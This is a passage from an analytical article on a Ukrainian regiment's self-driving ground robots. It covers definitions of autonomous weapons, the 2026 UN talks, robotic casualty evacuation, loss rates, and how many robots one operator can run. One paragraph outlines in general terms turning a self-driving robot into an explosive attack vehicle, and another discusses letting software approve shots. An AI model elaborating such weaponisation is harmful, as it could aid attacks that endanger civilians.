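The category depends on who selects the target, regardless of how much of the driving the software does. In the United States, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, whereas semi-autonomous ones do not. An American manufacturer could therefore add self-driving to a remote-controlled gun robot without triggering that review. Ukraine isn't bound by the directive, and CSIS found that the country had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon.

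The American definition may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 instructed the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Just Security reports a 90-day deadline, which would have fallen in early September.

### The UN talks in November 2026

A binding international agreement on autonomous weapons is still some way off. The countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapons, met in Geneva in November 2026, and many wanted to start negotiating one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiations or were open to them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

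But under the convention's consensus rule, all 128 member states have to agree. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Supporters of a treaty replied that the people who wrote the existing laws did not have automated targeting decisions in mind.

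The compromise, reached after 4 a.m. on 21 November, gives a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument. Only then will states decide whether it will be binding. The meeting's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, considered this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Some observers want states to consider a separate process in which a few countries could not block the rest. In 2023, the UN set 2026 as its target for a binding treaty.

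A treaty would probably not have affected Lava's supply run, because the UN guidance that Jurist cites also defines autonomous weapons by their ability to select and attack targets. But a treaty could still limit how the regiment uses later robots.

### Driving software on armed robots

In October, Lava said it also wanted to use the technology for combat tasks, and Kopach, the commander of its ground robot battalion, wants one dispatcher to oversee several machines. If both plans succeed, one person could direct supply and combat robots at the same time. RBC-Ukraine had reported in May that the regiment was working on AI control for robots and on new ways to use them in combat.

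Attack drones already use autonomous navigation, which CSIS reports raises the success rate of their strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, partly because the drone no longer needs a stable link. The simplest way to use autonomous navigation in a ground attack would be to load a self-driving robot with explosives instead of water and set an enemy-held house as its destination. A person would still choose the target, but perhaps an hour before the explosion. If the link failed on the way and civilians took shelter in the house, nobody could call off the attack.

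Lava's current method is poorly suited to this, since another robot would first have to scan the route to the enemy's door.

The data link becomes the main difficulty when a robot carries a gun. An operator can approve a shot only while the link works, and one purpose of autonomous driving is to keep robots useful when it doesn't. A robot that can reach a trench without a link but can't fire there is of limited use in an attack, so commanders would have a strong incentive to let software approve shots as well as drive.

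There are also good reasons not to treat self-driving as a step towards autonomous weapons. Driving software can distinguish grass from rock, but developers would have to separately add the ability to distinguish soldiers from civilians or recognise that someone is surrendering. The Ukrainian company DevDroid already offers AI that detects people, but the Lowy Institute describes it as an aid to the operators of the company's robots. Autonomous driving could improve human decisions about force, because an operator who doesn't have to steer has more time to study the picture before firing.

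Ukraine's official answer to the worry is to keep a "human in the loop". The Defence Ministry's AI centre, A1, which opened in March 2026, follows this approach, according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* ("The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy", 2026). The headline suggests that the centre is not pursuing full autonomy for its own sake. But the centre wants AI to play a larger part in attacks. Its head, Danylo Tsvok, calls AI Ukraine's "asymmetric response" to Russia's larger numbers.

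How much protection this offers depends on what "human in the loop" means. According to Just Security, the term roughly corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can attack by itself, but a person supervises it and can intervene. CSIS, however, uses "human-in-the-loop" for Ukrainian practices that let operators override autonomous functions, which sounds more like "on the loop".

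The difference matters most when the link to the operator fails. A robot that needs approval for each shot cannot fire, but one that fires unless an operator objects could keep shooting with nobody able to stop it.

A rule that requires human approval can also be easy to drop. Just Security cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. In 2023, Anduril's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. If a robot already has the software to select targets, a change of orders may be enough to turn it from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

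## Evacuating the wounded and running several robots per operator

Kopach next wants self-driving robots to evacuate the wounded. He told Objectiv that units will be able to make many more trips once such robots are in mass use, and he eventually wants one dispatcher to run several at once. Both plans require the software to drive much more of an ordinary route than it can now.

### How robots bring back the wounded

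Carrying one casualty out on foot can take a medic and two stretcher-bearers, according to UNITED24 Media, so one injury can put three more people in danger. A remotely operated robot can make the trip without them. Someone at the position usually has to help the casualty onto the robot, which then drives to a place where an evacuation team can take over.

The Liubart brigade, another National Guard unit, had evacuated about 30 wounded soldiers near Dobropillia during the year, according to Radio Liberty's *Ми за цей рік евакуювали близько 30 поранених* (2026). Its robot unit considers evacuation its hardest task. Evacuations are also a small part of ground robots' work, making up fewer than 5% of the missions Forterra reported for its Lancers.

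The Khartiia brigade, which belongs to the same corps as Lava, used a ground robot to evacuate a wounded soldier over 12 km, according to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian troops north of Kharkiv successfully evacuate injured soldier using ground robot*. The crew guided the robot with the help of a drone overhead. In December 2025, a TerMIT rescued three soldiers on a single charge in an operation that lasted more than ten hours, according to ArmyInform's *One for three* (2025).

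Bad weather can help evacuations because it keeps drones away. The 47th Brigade used a robot to evacuate three wounded soldiers together in rain and fog, but its operators could not see where the robot was going and had to guide it by coordinates, according to ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using a UGV* (2026). One soldier could not move by himself, and another could walk only with a comrade's help.

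Units seldom publicize failed evacuations, but ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) describes a January 2026 rescue that took 11 attempts. A soldier with a gunshot wound was lying effectively behind enemy positions. His brigade tried eight times to reach him, then called in a medical battalion that had a robot with an armoured capsule. Two robots were destroyed or abandoned before an attempt succeeded.

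The successful trip covered 64 km in 5 hours and 58 minutes, an average of 10.7 km/h. The battalion gives an average speed of 14 km/h. Both can be right if the battalion's figure excludes stops, which would have totaled nearly an hour and a half.

Aerial drones may take over some of this work. Objectiv also reported that soldiers on the Kupiansk front had flown a wounded man out with a heavy bomber drone in October, and called it the first such evacuation in the world.

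### What a passenger changes

A supply robot that stops in front of a thicket can wait for its operator. If an enemy drone finds it first, the unit loses the robot and its load. With a wounded soldier on board, the same stop could be fatal. Even without an attack, a long journey could harm the soldier. A tourniquet stops the bleeding from an arm or leg, but the risk of permanent damage to the limb rises after about two hours, and a 20 km journey at 6 km/h takes more than three.

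Stopping when in doubt is therefore a worse rule for an evacuation than for a delivery. Developers could let the robot push through tall grass more readily when it has a passenger, but this would increase the risk of hitting something hidden there.

Lava's method also needs a scan of the route, and soldiers are often wounded in places nobody has scanned. In September 2025, FPV drones destroyed a pickup carrying paratroopers near Kupiansk. A supply robot happened to be nearby, and after it unloaded, its crew sent it to fetch a critically wounded man, according to *Ground Robotic Complex Saves Life of 77th Air Assault Brigade Soldier* (2025). No other means of evacuation was available, and the crew could not have mapped the detour in advance.

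The return trip is easier to automate. If the robot has its own lidar, it can map the ground on the way out while an operator steers, then follow its own track back using a map at most a few hours old. If it loses its link on the way back, it should continue along the route, because the route leads to the doctors. If it loses its link on the way out and turns back, the casualty is left waiting.

Rough driving hardly harms ammunition or water, but it can be agonizing for someone with a broken leg and can restart bleeding. Kopach described today's ground robots as mostly a box on motors without suspension, in an August interview with the defence site Oboronka that Texty.org.ua's *Від 15 місій до 3–4* (2026) summarizes. Without suspension, the passenger feels nearly every bump. On a wavy track, the vertical acceleration is roughly:

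a = (2πv / L)² h

Here v is the speed, L is the distance between bumps and h is their height above the average level of the track. With bumps 5 cm high and 2 m apart, a robot moving at 10 km/h subjects its passenger to accelerations of up to 3.8 m/s², or about 40% of gravity. Halving the speed to 5 km/h cuts this to a quarter, but the journey takes twice as long, which gives drones twice as much time to find the robot. Lava's operators can already set the speed for individual stretches, so they could slow the robot only where the track is worst.

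Responsibility is harder to settle with autonomous driving than with remote control, where a commander orders the trip and an operator drives. A casualty might die because a developer made the software too cautious, or because the operator was busy steering another robot. In the second case, much of the responsibility would lie with whoever decided how many robots one person should run. Lava has not said how it would handle such cases. A fair judgement would also consider the alternatives, since a risky robot evacuation may still be better than sending three people on foot or leaving the soldier where he is.

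### How much of a typical route the software can drive

InternetUA reports that the software can on average handle 20–30% of typical routes, citing Kopach's interview with Radio Liberty but not quoting him on this point. It gives no number of test runs and doesn't define a typical route, so the figure is best treated as a commander's rough estimate.

The estimate could mean that the software drives 20–30% of the length of an average route and an operator drives the rest, or that it can complete 20–30% of all routes with little or no help and is of no use on the others. The first reading fits the words "on average" better.

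The difference would affect how a unit uses the software. If every route is a mixture, every robot needs an operator for most of its journey. If a quarter of the routes are suitable, the unit can leave those to the software and steer the robots on the rest. The saving in steering time is similar, at most about a quarter, but only in the second case could a dispatcher look after several robots on the suitable routes.

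The second case would also be more useful for evacuations, because a commander could find out in advance which positions a self-driving robot can reach, instead of learning on the way that an operator has to intervene every few hundred metres.

### Which losses autonomy could prevent

A direct quotation from Kopach supports InternetUA's figure for how long ground robots last on active sectors. He told Oboronka in August that a robot might survive only three or four missions, "as now at Kupiansk", down from eight or nine before that and 12 to 15 earlier still. Both figures come from Kopach, but he gave them about three months apart.

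| Period, according to Kopach | Missions per robot | Approximate loss per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 12–15 | 7–8% |
| Later | 8–9 | 11–13% |
| August 2026, Kupiansk | 3–4 | 25–33% |

The last column assumes that the risk is the same on every mission and that the count includes the mission on which the robot is lost. If robots complete three or four missions and are lost on the next, the current risk of loss is 20–25% per mission.

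These losses can't be typical of the whole front. If every robot lasted only three or four missions, Ukraine would have lost roughly 8,000 to 10,000 robots in October, when it ran more than 31,000 missions. At that rate, the 22,000 robots that the state had ordered by July would last less than three months.

A wounded soldier rides the robot only on the return journey. If the robot has a 25% chance of being destroyed on a round trip and both directions are equally dangerous, it has a 13% chance of being destroyed on the way back. Crews can reduce this risk by waiting for fog or using an armoured capsule, and a passenger may survive the loss of the robot. Still, the risk shows why the Liubart brigade finds evacuations so difficult.

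Autonomous driving can help most directly when a robot loses its link or an operator makes a mistake. It does much less against mines and drones:

| Cause of loss | What autonomous driving could change |
|---|---|
| Lost link | The robot keeps moving instead of stopping in the open |
| Driver error | The software does not get tired, but makes mistakes of its own |
| Mines | No direct protection; repeated use of one mapped route may make mining easier |
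| FPV drones | No direct protection; fewer halts give drones less time to attack |

Kopach attributes the shorter lives of robots entirely to enemy action: mines, drones on fibre-optic cable, more FPV attacks in general and a deliberate effort to hunt robots, to which he said Russian forces assign separate drone crews. Other units describe the same problem. ArmyInform's *Four wounded soldiers rescued in 12 hours* (2026) reports that the 93rd Brigade evacuated four soldiers in that time near Kostiantynivka while Russian forces hunted its robots with FPV drones and laid mines remotely. ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026) describes a robot that had to cross heavily mined ground under many drones to fetch a soldier who had lost part of a leg to a mine.

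This suggests that autonomy addresses the smaller part of the problem, though the causes overlap. If a robot loses its link, stops and is then hit by a drone, its unit will probably record a drone strike, even though the robot might have escaped if it had kept driving. Nobody has published figures that separate out such cases.

The possible gain depends heavily on the missing figures. Suppose a unit loses 30% of its robots on each mission, so that a robot lasts 3.3 missions on average. If a fifth of those losses began with a lost link or a driver's mistake and the software prevented all of them, the loss rate would fall to 24% and the average would rise to 4.2 missions. If half of the losses began that way, the average would double to 6.7 missions.

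Kopach puts more emphasis on speed. He said most robots at the front reach 10–15 km/h, which is now too slow to travel supply routes safely. He called the armed ones "Persian elephants" and said he wanted "Arabian steeds" that dash in, do their job and gallop back. Faster robots would make the software's task harder, because at 30 km/h a robot crosses 20 m of visible track in 2.4 seconds.

Lava is also working with Brave1 and the digital ministry on an AI system that detects an approaching FPV drone by camera, small radar or sound, then stops it with a net or a shotgun blast. The models learn from data that the unit's robots have collected over the past few years. The system could protect a remote-controlled robot just as well as a self-driving one.

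### How many robots one person could run

Suppose the software drives for a share a of the time. Each robot then needs its operator for the remaining 1 − a, and N robots together need N(1 − a). One person has only one full share of attention to give, so the limit is:

N = 1 / (1 − a)

At 93%, the figure from Lava's run, the limit is about 14 robots per operator. At 25%, the middle of the range for typical routes, it is 1.3, which in practice means one robot.

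But Lava's 93% is a share of the distance, whereas an operator's workload depends on time. Operators take over on difficult ground, where the robot probably moves more slowly. Lava has not published any speeds, but if the software drove at 6 km/h and the operator at 2 km/h, the software's 18.6 km would have taken 3.1 hours and the operator's 1.4 km would have taken 0.7 hours. The operator would then have been steering for 18% of the driving time, which lowers the limit to about five robots.

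| Route | Speed of software / operator | Operator's share of time | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava's run | Equal | 7% | 14.3 |
| Lava's run | 6 / 2 km/h | 18% | 5.4 |
| Lava's run | 12 / 2 km/h | 31% | 3.2 |
| Typical route, 25% by software | Equal | 75% | 1.3 |
| Typical route, 25% by software | 6 / 2 km/h | 90% | 1.1 |

Faster software reduces the number of robots one operator can run, because each robot finishes the easy stretches sooner and needs the operator again sooner. The operator still completes more deliveries per day.

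Researchers call the number of robots one person can run "fan-out", a term that Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced in 2003. A common formula divides the time a robot can manage alone by the time its operator must then spend on it, and adds one. For Lava's run at the assumed speeds, dividing 3.1 by 0.7 and adding one gives the same 5.4.

### Why the practical limit is lower

The formula assumes that the robots take turns. In reality, two may need help at the same time, and one of them has to wait. A standard model from queueing theory, originally for a mechanic who looks after several machines, gives an idea of how often this happens. With the speeds of 6 and 2 km/h, and with takeovers that vary randomly in timing and length, the results are:

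| Robots per operator | Time the operator spends steering | Time at least one robot is waiting | Average wait per 20 km run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 7% | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 51% | 18% | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 76% | 50% | 47 minutes |

With five robots per operator, each would stand still in the kill zone for an average of 47 minutes on every run. Two or three robots look much more realistic. Even that may be optimistic, because takeovers at the front tend to cluster. Jamming can affect several robots at once, and robots following each other along one track reach the same thicket within minutes of each other.

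Experiments also show that people take time to notice a problem and understand it. In a 2008 study, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell simulated the control of several aerial drones. Including waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and by 36% in a highly automated system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions. Purely as an illustration, applying these reductions to Lava's 5.4 would leave between 1.8 and 3.5 robots per operator.

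Julie Adams and colleagues reported in 2023 that one person had directed a swarm of 100 ground and aerial robots in a DARPA field exercise, although the person's estimated workload often exceeded the threshold for overload. That commander gave orders to groups of robots, which a dispatcher can't do when they have to steer each robot around its own obstacles, especially if one is carrying a casualty.

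The regiment also plans for operators to use the attention they no longer spend on steering both to run more robots and, as Mukhina describes, to look out for mines and drones. But an operator who is watching one robot's surroundings can't steer another. If each robot needs the operator's eyes for half of the time that the software is driving, the limit at the assumed speeds drops from 5.4 robots per operator to 1.7.

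Other people or software could keep watch. Many ground robots already travel with a drone overhead, but its crew adds to the number of people needed. If each robot in a group of three needs its own drone pilot, the group still takes four people, including the robot operator. One drone could cover several robots if they stayed close together, but they would then be easier to find and attack as a group.

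A dispatcher handling both evacuation and supply robots could give priority to a robot carrying a casualty. The casualty would wait less, but the dispatcher might have to leave another robot standing halfway through a thicket. A unit could avoid this by giving each evacuation its own operator and grouping only the supply robots.
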